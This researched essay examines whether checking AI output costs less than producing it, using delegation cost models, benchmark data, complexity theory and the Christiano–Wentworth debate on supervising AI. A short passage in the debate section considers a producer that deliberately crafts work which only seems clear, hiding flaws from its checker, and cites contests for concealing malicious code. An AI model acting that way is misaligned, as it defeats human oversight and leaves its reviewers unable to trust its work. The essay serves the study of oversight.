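# Is checking AI-produced work cheaper than producing it?

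## What is compared when checking is called cheaper than producing

People who give work to an AI system usually still decide for themselves whether the result is good enough to use. The system is then the producer and the person is the checker, though a human or a machine can fill either role. Because AI systems can now write more code, reports and proofs than any staff could, this arrangement works only if checking takes much less effort than producing. Many plans for supervising AI assume that it does.

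In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described a general principle that checking work is easier than producing it in many domains. Spectators can see who is winning a game they couldn't play well themselves, and buyers can pick the smartphone they prefer without knowing how to build one. A programmer told that a certain line fails on a certain input can confirm the bug much faster than she could have found it. Leike also cited the common belief among computer scientists that P and NP differ, which roughly means that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

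Leike wanted to train AI to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. That plan makes sense only if people can judge such research more easily than they can do it, and he claimed that they can. He also granted exceptions: it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature, and he doubted that anyone has a good way of telling which economic policies are good. Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have argued at length over whether expert work is another exception.

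The principle also explains why people put up with unreliable tools. John D. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an AI system that often fails can still be useful if checking is far easier than generating. His examples come from mathematics. Nobody can in practice recover two 1000-digit primes from their product, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. Substituting a proposed solution into a differential equation shows whether it works. Some optimization programs supply a certificate with their answer, which is extra material that lets a checker confirm the answer without repeating the search, so a phone can confirm what a large machine found.

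A case from 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. The Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for decades, concerns maps built from polynomials. It holds that if a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the map has a polynomial inverse. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge refuted it with a map that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several mathematicians soon verified it. The whole counterexample fits in one social media post:

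F(x, y, z) = ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Confirming that the determinant is −2 at every point takes some algebra. The rest of the check needs only arithmetic, which shows that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot have an inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

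### Three different comparisons

Most AI output does not look like this, and for ordinary work the phrase "checking is cheaper" can refer to three different things.

One comparison is between the time a person needs to check a piece of work and the time she would need to do it herself. The first divided by the second is the checking ratio, and Leike's examples are all claims that it is small. The best broad measurement comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of those tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, a ratio of 0.27. The figure is rough because experts reported their own completion times, and other experts did the grading. The graders also ranked deliverables against each other, which is not quite what a reviewer does in an office.

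Another comparison, between the cost of human checking and the cost of machine production, gives the opposite result for the same tasks. At median wages, those 109 minutes of review cost $86, while GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about 76 cents. Checking was a quarter of the work when a person did both jobs, but the same checking costs more than a hundred times as much as production when a machine does the producing.

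The remaining comparison is between the rate at which items arrive and review capacity, the rate at which the available reviewers can check them properly. Review capacity has to keep pace with arrivals. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per GDPval task, so one copy running without a break would keep about 24 reviewers busy if they worked as fast as the graders did, even though the checking ratio for these tasks strongly favours checking. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, formalises the general point that when checking costs much more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much work the checkers can review, and cheaper generation barely helps.

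Computer security offers a real case of Leike's example, a bug that somebody else points out. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it pays outside security firms to confirm what the models find. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those to be valid. Checking each candidate was presumably easier than the search would have been for a human, but the backlog still grew, and Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step". Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws by the same date.

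The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme behind many of these searches, describes the steps that take up the time. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for the more serious bugs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, while others asked for reports without prior vetting. By November, 3,225 findings had gone out unvetted, which left the checking to the maintainers.

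Before AI, the effort of producing work limited how much reviewers had to check. If an author needs four hours to produce something that an editor can judge in one, a single editor can keep up with four authors, and people with little to offer have some reason not to spend the four hours. Arvind Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 settings where AI removes this limit, including cover letters, grant proposals, patent applications and pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before they are merged). Reviewers in any of these settings can fall behind even if the checking ratio stays the same.

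### Which tasks are easy to check

The checking ratio varies enormously from task to task. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sorted tasks into three classes. One class is much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, but a finished grid can be checked quickly. The questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, can require a search through hundreds of websites, but a checker can look up a proposed answer directly. Instagram took a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works.

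In a second class of tasks, checking and producing take about equal effort. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following another person's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Work in Wei's last class is harder to check than to propose. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Inventing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but learning whether it does people any good would take years. Those years are mostly feedback delay, the time before results show whether the work was right, and hiring more reviewers does not shorten it.

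The Instagram example is weaker than it looks. A checker always checks against a specification, a statement of what the work must do or show, and the layperson's specification is that the pages load and the buttons respond. Firefox met that standard for all its users, yet the Glasswing update reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing one of Anthropic's models. Checking that a program appears to work takes little effort, but checking that the same program is safe falls elsewhere in Wei's scheme.

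*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, provides some measurements for the essay example by comparing the cost of generating a false article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, an article cost 1.38 cents and the check cost 17.89 cents, 13 times as much. For the cheapest writing models the ratio passed 100. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. Human wages can't explain the gap, because AI did the checking too. I don't think this proves that essays in general are harder to check than to write, because a careful writer also has to look up the facts, and a fabricated article is cheap partly because its producer skipped that step. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes the same problem in research papers, where AI generates plausible text and the checker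 has to establish whether it is reliable.

A task can also move between classes. Wei points out that preparation, done once, makes every later check quicker. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at a glance. With a thorough set of test cases, a computer can judge a program that would be tedious to read. Preparation does not always help this much. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of the famous ones helps, but some correct answers will not be on it. If preparation takes K minutes and cuts each check from v minutes to w, it saves time overall once there are more than K/(v − w) items to check. Ten hours spent on tests that save 20 minutes per check therefore save time overall from the 31st item on. Preparation rarely saves time for a one-off report, unless many people will each have to check it for themselves.

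Wei is mainly interested in how easy checking helps the producer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well, so an automatic check serves as a training signal. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His criteria for verifiability are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality, not just passed or failed. Google's AlphaEvolve repeatedly proposes and tests solutions to problems of this kind, such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon.

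If the law is right, AI ability will have what Wei calls a jagged edge, with the best output on tasks that have automatic checks. Human reviewers will then have a harder job with work that has no automatic check, because the AI had the least feedback to learn from in training and the work is slow to judge.

The law is only a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is partly circular. Wei notes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify, but he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks have trouble becoming popular. GDPval is one of the exceptions. Its graders needed over an hour per comparison and agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so it does not meet at least two of Wei's five conditions. Yet the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work to a professional's rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. Models therefore also improve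 at tasks that are hard to check, though reviewers find it harder to say by how much.

### When delegating saves time

How small does the checking ratio have to be? Let H be the time a person needs to do the task by hand and v the time she needs to check the machine's version. Let p be the acceptance rate, the share of produced items that are good enough to use. Suppose for now that her checks are perfect and that she redoes every rejected item from scratch. A delegated task then costs her v minutes every time, plus H minutes in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the work fails. Delegating saves time when v + (1 − p)H is less than H, which simplifies to

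v/H < p

Checking AI output is worthwhile if the time it takes, as a fraction of the time needed to do the work yourself, is smaller than the fraction of output that is usable. For example, if checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, more than a quarter of the output must be usable.

GDPval used the same calculation, with the model's running time added, and its checking ratio was 0.27. GPT-4o's acceptance rate of 12.5% was below that ratio, and experts using it would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed. The small model o4-mini, at 29.1%, was just above it, for a speed of 1.02 times normal. GPT-5 reached 1.12 times normal, whereas comparing only its running time with the expert's, and ignoring review, gives a factor of 90. Asking the model again after each failure does not change the threshold, because the expected time becomes v/p, which is below H under the same condition.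 Retries do make both gains and losses larger. With unlimited retries, GPT-5's speed rises to 1.39 times normal and GPT-4o's drops to 0.46.

The estimate is for 2025 models and is strict, because it counts a deliverable as usable only when a grader preferred it to the expert's own. When graders re-examined GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If all the others were usable, the acceptance rate was nearer 0.8 and the speedup about 2.2 times. Better models will increase the speedup, but Solomon Lijo (2026) observes in *Counting the Bandages* that even a perfect, instantaneous model would leave 109 minutes of review in place of 404 minutes of work, making the expert at most 3.7 times faster unless review also sped up.

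Real checkers miss things. Let d be the detection rate, the share of faulty items that the checker catches, and let L be the loss, in minutes, from each missed error, meaning a fault in work that she accepted. The expected cost of delegating one task is then

v + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

The terms are the check, the redoing of faulty work she catches, and the damage from faulty work she misses. Take a two-hour task (H = 120) with a half-hour check (v = 30), an acceptance rate of 0.7 and a detection rate of 0.8. Checking and redoing take 58.8 minutes on average. She misses faults in six tasks out of a hundred, which adds 0.06L, where L is the time needed to fix a missed error. If L is 600 minutes, the total is 94.8 minutes and delegating saves time. The total rises to 130.8 minutes if L is 1,200, so she should do the job herself. The two options take the same time when L is 1,020 minutes,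 or 17 hours.

She can use the same numbers to work out when checking is worthwhile, since accepting everything unread would carry an expected loss of (1 − p)L.

| Loss per missed error (minutes) | Accept unchecked | Check, then accept or redo | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 64.8 | 120 |
| 600 | 180 | 94.8 | 120 |
| 1,200 | 360 | 130.8 | 120 |

When the loss is below 245 minutes, using the AI's work unchecked takes the least time overall. Delegating to the AI and having a person review the work makes sense only when the loss is between 245 and 1,020 minutes.

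Lijo calculates the same kind of break-even point from published experiments. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Lijo doubts that many clients would agree to that.

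The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot.

In this model, work done by hand has no errors, which overstates how reliable the human is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a similar model in which the worker can also make errors. If the worker in the example can make errors too, both in tasks she does by hand and in those she redoes after a rejection, the conclusion at a loss of 1,200 minutes reverses once her error rate rises slightly above 1%.

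The formula also leaves out the time she spends writing instructions and waiting, and it assumes that she never rejects good work. If she wrongly rejected one good item in ten, each task would take another 8.4 minutes. But a rejected draft is often worth repairing, which may take much less time than H.

The checking time, v, is a choice. Someone writing a document generally knows when it is done. A checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking, as the engineering professor Karen Feigh explains in remarks reported in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026). Lijo models the search with an old result about looking for hidden objects. If she looks steadily with no idea where the fault is, the chance that she has still not found it shrinks exponentially with time. Under that rule, a checker who catches 80% of faults in 30 minutes would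 catch about 94% in 53 minutes. At a loss of 1,200, the longer check reduces the total to about 108 minutes, which makes delegation worthwhile after all. But this assumes that she would recognise the fault when she saw it. If she lacks the knowledge to do so, the extra 23 minutes do not help.

The acceptance rate, p, also depends on who checks the work and what they are checking for. Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares severity ratings for vulnerabilities that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for a vendor that sells security products, but the ratings come from Anthropic's published ledger. A reviewer who accepts only serious bugs will have a much lower p than one who accepts any real bug.

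A wrong belief about p causes its own damage, because people and machines check work less carefully when they expect it to be good. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it 3%, it mostly did not check, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the values he had set, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

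Finally, the formula adds up minutes as if they all came from one person's time. Huang and colleagues separate the worker's loss from the institution's and show that a perfectly rational worker may then delegate too much and check too little. Suppose that a missed error loses the firm 1,200 minutes but the employee who let it through only 200. She loses the least time by accepting everything unread, an average of 60 minutes a task, while the firm loses 360. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts the same problem across whole economies. As automation keeps getting cheaper and expert checking does not, firms put work into use without waiting for someone to read it.

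## What complexity theory shows about finding and checking answers

The belief that P and NP differ, which Leike cited, comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. The theory gives an exact meaning to "easy to check but hard to find". Its standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, which work like on/off switches, and clauses, which are rules about the switches. Each clause mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". The question is whether any setting of all the switches obeys every clause. The standard benchmark collection used for experiments in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) includes puzzles with 100 variables and 430 clauses. Checking a proposed setting takes at most 430 tests, one per clause.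 There are 2^100 possible settings, about 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Programs called SAT solvers do much better than that by ruling out huge groups of settings at once. They solve benchmark formulas of this size in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every 3-SAT formula.

### What P and NP contain

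P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and where no certificate passes the check if the right answer is "no". The certificate for a 3-SAT formula is an assignment of true or false to its variables that satisfies every clause. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

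Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem herself. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he believes they differ and doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP, including the search for mathematical proofs. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

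NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, meaning checkable in polynomial time, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. A proof that P and NP differ would establish that some of these problems are hard to solve. It would not apply to economic policies or research reports, because nobody has shown how to check those in polynomial time.

The classes also describe the worst case. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP, but the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use. P and NP could also differ while solvers and neural networks still work well on the problems people care about.

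### How far apart finding and checking are

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which theorists used to widely accept as an estimate of the gap between finding and checking answers for 3-SAT. Under ETH, there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

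The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supported their refutations with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

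Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a new upper bound on the number of steps, which is 2 raised to a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). As n grows, log log n/√(log n) approaches zero, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n and no fixed c can work.

But that fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every setting on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of variables and clauses is more than a billion binary digits long. Anthropic's algorithm is no more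 practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it but still estimates that it would beat the best known methods for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

The refutation therefore changes nothing for a formula with 100 variables, and it leaves most of the theoretical gap between finding and checking. Every known method for finding a setting still takes far more than polynomial time, and the new algorithms don't speed up other famous NP problems, such as planning the shortest tour through a list of cities. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to saying that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^c for any fixed c below 1, such as n^0.99. They show that many results that relied on ETH still hold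 under this conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents.

The episode exposes a weakness in the claim that finding is harder than checking. We know that checking a 3-SAT answer is fast because we can count the clause tests, but the difficulty of finding one is only a conjecture, based largely on many clever people's failure to find a fast method. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a draft from two years earlier that lists such failures among the reasons for believing that P and NP differ, while conceding that they are not mathematical evidence. People believed ETH, which turned out to be false, for much the same reason.

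### A cheap check for a long calculation

In some cases a checker can confirm a long calculation with a small fraction of the work it took, even without a certificate. One example is the multiplication of matrices, which here are square grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications by the schoolbook method. There are n² entries, so the whole product takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n = 1,000.

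Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this using randomness. The checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and then multiplies C by r. If C is correct, the last two results always match. Each of these three steps takes a million multiplications of individual numbers, so one round of the test takes three million.

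If C is wrong, some row contains a wrong entry. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one for that entry's position. The last toss determines whether the entry's error is included in the row's total. The two outcomes give different discrepancies, so at most one of them can be zero. Each round therefore detects a wrong product with probability at least one half. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number the schoolbook method needs, and the probability that all twenty miss an error is at most 1 in 2^20, just under one in a million.

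For the same effort, a spot check is far less likely than Freivalds' test to catch a single error. With 60 million multiplications, the checker could recompute 60,000 of the million entries in C. If only one entry were wrong, she would miss it 94% of the time. Each round of Freivalds' test combines all the entries in a row into one total, so a single error anywhere has an even chance of showing up. A person who reviews a long report can usually only spot-check it, because its paragraphs can't be combined into a total that would reveal an error.

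The advantage of Freivalds' test also depends on how fast the multiplication is. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 included a method of multiplying matrices in about n^2.25 steps. A round of the test still takes about n² steps. If constant factors are ignored, though they matter a great deal in practice, the schoolbook method takes about 1,000 times as many steps as a round of the test at n = 1,000, while the new method takes about 6 times as many.

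### Finding one flaw and showing that there is none

A producer can prove that a 3-SAT formula has a solution by showing one, but to prove that it has none, she has to rule out every setting of its variables, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that always does this. Deciding whether a formula is unsolvable is a problem in co-NP, the class where every "no" answer has a short certificate, which in this case is a setting that solves the formula. Most theorists expect that NP and co-NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then in any proof system, some unsolvable formulas have no short proof that they are unsolvable.

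A colouring puzzle shows how different the two kinds of claim can be. The puzzle is to colour each whole number from 1 to N red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for N = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a computer proof in 2016 that it is impossible for N = 7,825, and that proof took up about 200 terabytes.

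The same difference applies to software review. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on that input. This is why outside firms could confirm Claude's vulnerability reports one at a time. But confirming any number of reports doesn't show that the software has no other vulnerabilities. If the attack's length and the program's running time are limited, deciding whether a successful attack exists is a problem in NP, and deciding whether none exists is in co-NP. Without those limits, no algorithm can answer the question for every program.

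Plans that have to work against an opponent can be harder still. A good plan needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, at every turn. If the number of moves is limited, such problems belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP. Having a plan doesn't by itself provide a quick way to check that it covers every case.

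### A program that is easy to write and hard to check

John Wentworth offers a case where producing looks easier than checking. The task is to write a computer program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a few seconds, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

To prove this, suppose that some program H could always determine whether a program halts on a particular input. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that reads a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program halts when it runs on its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly if it doesn't halt. That is impossible, so H cannot exist.

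Wentworth's example compares an easy version of producing with the hardest version of checking. The producer can choose any program, while the checker must handle every program anyone could send. If the producer picks a program with no loops or recursive calls, the checker can see at once that it halts. People who replied to Wentworth based several defences on this point.

One defence is to make the producer supply a proof along with the program. The checker then only has to follow the proof mechanically, and can reject anything that comes without one. A program that halts always has a proof that it does, because a record of its complete run is enough. But that record can be of any length, and no formula can limit its length in advance. If one could, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it up to that limit, which is impossible. In any sound formal system, some programs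 that run forever have no proof that they do. The defence therefore works only if the checker is willing to reject good work whose proof is missing or too long. It also needs a format for proofs, which most professional work doesn't have.

Paul Christiano replied that the checker can send unclear items back. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile instead of buying better measuring equipment. Similarly, she can refuse a program if its halting depends on a deep question in mathematics. This is sensible, and it is how most people deal with contractors, but the checker also has to examine the items she rejects. If only one submission in ten is both good and clear, she has to look at ten on average to accept one. Some jobs may have no clear version.

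Sending back unclear work also depends on the checker's ability to tell what is clear. Wentworth answered that a producer who wants to deceive the checker will look for work that seems clear and isn't. Christiano thought that someone else could then point out the trick, and that the checker would recognise it. He had looked at entries from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could see the trick quickly once somebody explained it. Wentworth was not persuaded, because if there were tricks that people couldn't recognise even with help, people would mostly fail to notice that such cases existed.

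Christiano's evidence supports the claim that help from someone who points out flaws should raise the detection rate. For a lot of work, that is enough to make delegation worthwhile, but it doesn't let the checker conclude that no flaws remain. Another participant objected that a team can keep finding and fixing problems without ever having good grounds to say that the code does what they want.

The most mathematical reply was that checking can never be harder than finding if the checker may choose the system of proof. Suppose the producer has a method that takes any question of a certain kind and either finds a proof of "yes" or correctly reports that there is none. The checker can then ignore the proof and run the same method herself. This argument is correct, and it also shows that P is contained in NP. But it guarantees only that checking takes no more work than solving the problem again,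 which allows a checking ratio of 1, where delegating saves no time. The argument also assumes that the checker can run the producer's method, which a person reviewing the work of a more capable AI system can't do unaided. It doesn't apply to the halting problem, because no such method exists for it.

Complexity theory helps explain Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli. The diet is easier to propose than to check only because the person proposing it hasn't found out whether it works. Someone who had found out would have trial results to share, which would make checking easier.

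Cook's pair of 1,000-digit primes is a less exotic example than halting programs. A computer can pick and multiply such primes almost instantly. Given only the product, it can quickly tell that the number is not prime, but no known method is practical for telling whether a product of this kind has exactly two prime factors or more. The producer already has a short certificate, the two primes, and only has to pass them on. The sources behind a figure in a report are a similar certificate, although a checker who isn't given them can usually find them again, slowly.

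### Questioning a powerful prover

A prover can also convince a checker by answering questions instead of supplying a written certificate. In the 1980s theorists began to study these interactive proofs, in which the checker has limited computing power and the prover has unlimited power but may be lying. The checker chooses her questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the method that made these proofs powerful. It lets a prover convince the checker of how many settings satisfy a formula. A small formula from Dias and Lima illustrates this. It has three switches and two clauses: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses, and the prover wants to convince the checker of that count.

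The first step is to turn the formula into algebra. Write 1 for on and 0 for off. Then a + b − ab equals 1 if at least one of a and b is on, and 0 if neither is. Multiplying the expressions for the two clauses gives

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)

This equals 1 for settings that obey both clauses and 0 for the rest, so it sums to 5 over all eight settings. Algebra helps because the checker can also put in numbers other than 0 and 1.

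In round 1 the prover leaves x₁ open, adds up the expression over the four settings of the other switches, and sends the resulting polynomial, x₁ + 2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Then she picks a random number for x₁, say 7, where the polynomial equals 9. In round 2 the prover has to defend the claim that the total with x₁ = 7 is 9, this time leaving x₂ open.

| Round | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next value to defend |
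|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 + x₂ − 6x₂² | 7 + 2 = 9 | 2 | −15 |
| 3 | 5x₃ − 10 | −10 − 5 = −15 | 5 | 15 |

After round 3, the checker puts 7, 2 and 5 into the original expression herself. She gets (−5) × (−3) = 15, which matches, so she accepts the count.

Suppose the prover had claimed six settings instead. The values of his first polynomial at 0 and 1 would have to add up to 6, so he couldn't send the true one. If he sent 2x₁ + 2, it would agree with the true polynomial only at x₁ = 0. At x₁ = 7 it equals 16 instead of the correct 9, so he would start round 2 with another false claim. He escapes detection only if one of the checker's random numbers lands where a false polynomial and the true one agree. Otherwise she catches him when she does her own calculation at the end.

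This is a waste of effort for an eight-setting formula, but the checker's work grows slowly as formulas get larger. With 100 variables and 430 clauses, there are 100 rounds, and the prover's polynomials contain at most 1,390 coefficients in total. If the checker does her arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2^100 and picks her random numbers from that whole range, she accepts a false claim with probability below 1 in 10^26. The same exchange can convince her that a formula has no working settings, even though nobody knows how to write a short certificate that always establishes this.

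Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer with that much memory can also work out the best strategy for any prover, so problems outside PSPACE have no interactive proofs. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE. It covers problems such as deciding whether a player in a game has an answer to every move, and it inspired some proposals for having AI systems debate before a human judge.

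The prover's work is still just as hard. In the 100-variable case, the prover may have to add up an astronomical number of terms before answering the first question. The result shows that a weak checker can verify a strong producer's claim, provided the producer can do the work and the claim has an exact mathematical form.

### What human reviewers usually lack

All these methods start from a formal specification. If two people disagree about whether a setting satisfies the 430 clauses, they can settle it by counting. The interactive proof also needs a claim into which the checker can put numbers such as 7, 2 and 5 and calculate a result. The claim that a market report covers the important risks has no formal specification. Someone could replace it with a formal requirement, such as that the report mention every risk on a list, but the value of the check would then depend on how well the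 list covers the important risks.

The theory also assumes that the checker carries out every step correctly. A person who makes a mistake in one clause test out of a thousand would complete all 430 tests without a mistake only about 65% of the time. Experts reading mathematics face harder steps. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his own field, even after hearing its authors present it. He writes that you sometimes have to trust the authors and others who have hopefully read the paper.

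Repeating a check improves human review less than it improves Freivalds' test. Each round of the test uses new coin tosses and has at least an even chance of catching any error, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so twenty rounds bring the chance of a miss below one in a million. A reviewer who doesn't understand the faulty step in an argument will probably miss the error on the twentieth reading too, and other reviewers with the same training may also miss it.

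Finally, a certificate that counts as short in complexity theory can be far too long for a person to check. A check that takes n³ steps on an input of length n runs in polynomial time. For an input of length 1,000, that is a billion steps, which a computer can finish in seconds. A person doing one step a second without stopping would need more than 30 years.

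## When judging work takes the same expertise as doing it

A client can ask for a good refrigerator, a secure app or a sound safety argument without being able to specify exactly what would count as one. The guarantees of complexity theory don't apply to such requests, so people have to argue from experience about whether checking is easier than producing, as Christiano and Wentworth have since 2022.

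The dispute began with a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano took it to mean that people couldn't check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. He replied that this doesn't match experience in research and development, where he finds work much easier to check than to produce in virtually every field.

### Christiano's examples and their conditions

Christiano gave several examples of work that is easier to judge than to produce, starting with his own field, computer science. Recognising a good paper is easier than writing one, and even a mediocre theorist can recognise an important new idea that she could not have come up with. Confirming that general relativity explains known phenomena is much easier than inventing the theory. Buyers who could never build a graphics chip can run programs on one and see how it performs. Checking that software is good is also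 easier than writing it.

Most of these examples come with conditions. The person checking software must be able to use it, and the programmer must write good tests and explain clearly what they did and why. Machine-learning papers usually contain too little data to judge, so the checker also needs the code or independent replications. For chips, Christiano is completely confident only when the checker can experiment on the finished product. He extends the claim to philosophy, futurism and alignment ideas, particularly if the author has to supply a convincing justification, but grants that other people's intuitions differ about these fields.

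Some of the conditions require little work from the checker, because an AI producer can write the tests and explanations itself. But replicating a paper is a research project, so a checker who has to do it herself may save little time over doing the original work.

Christiano's physics example has a similar problem. He says that checking how results from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim is easier than designing and building the collider, but physicists built the collider to check theories. Checking one of those theories took far more work than proposing it. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists needed thousands of people and a 27-kilometre tunnel to confirm it in 2012.

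### Knowing what to ask

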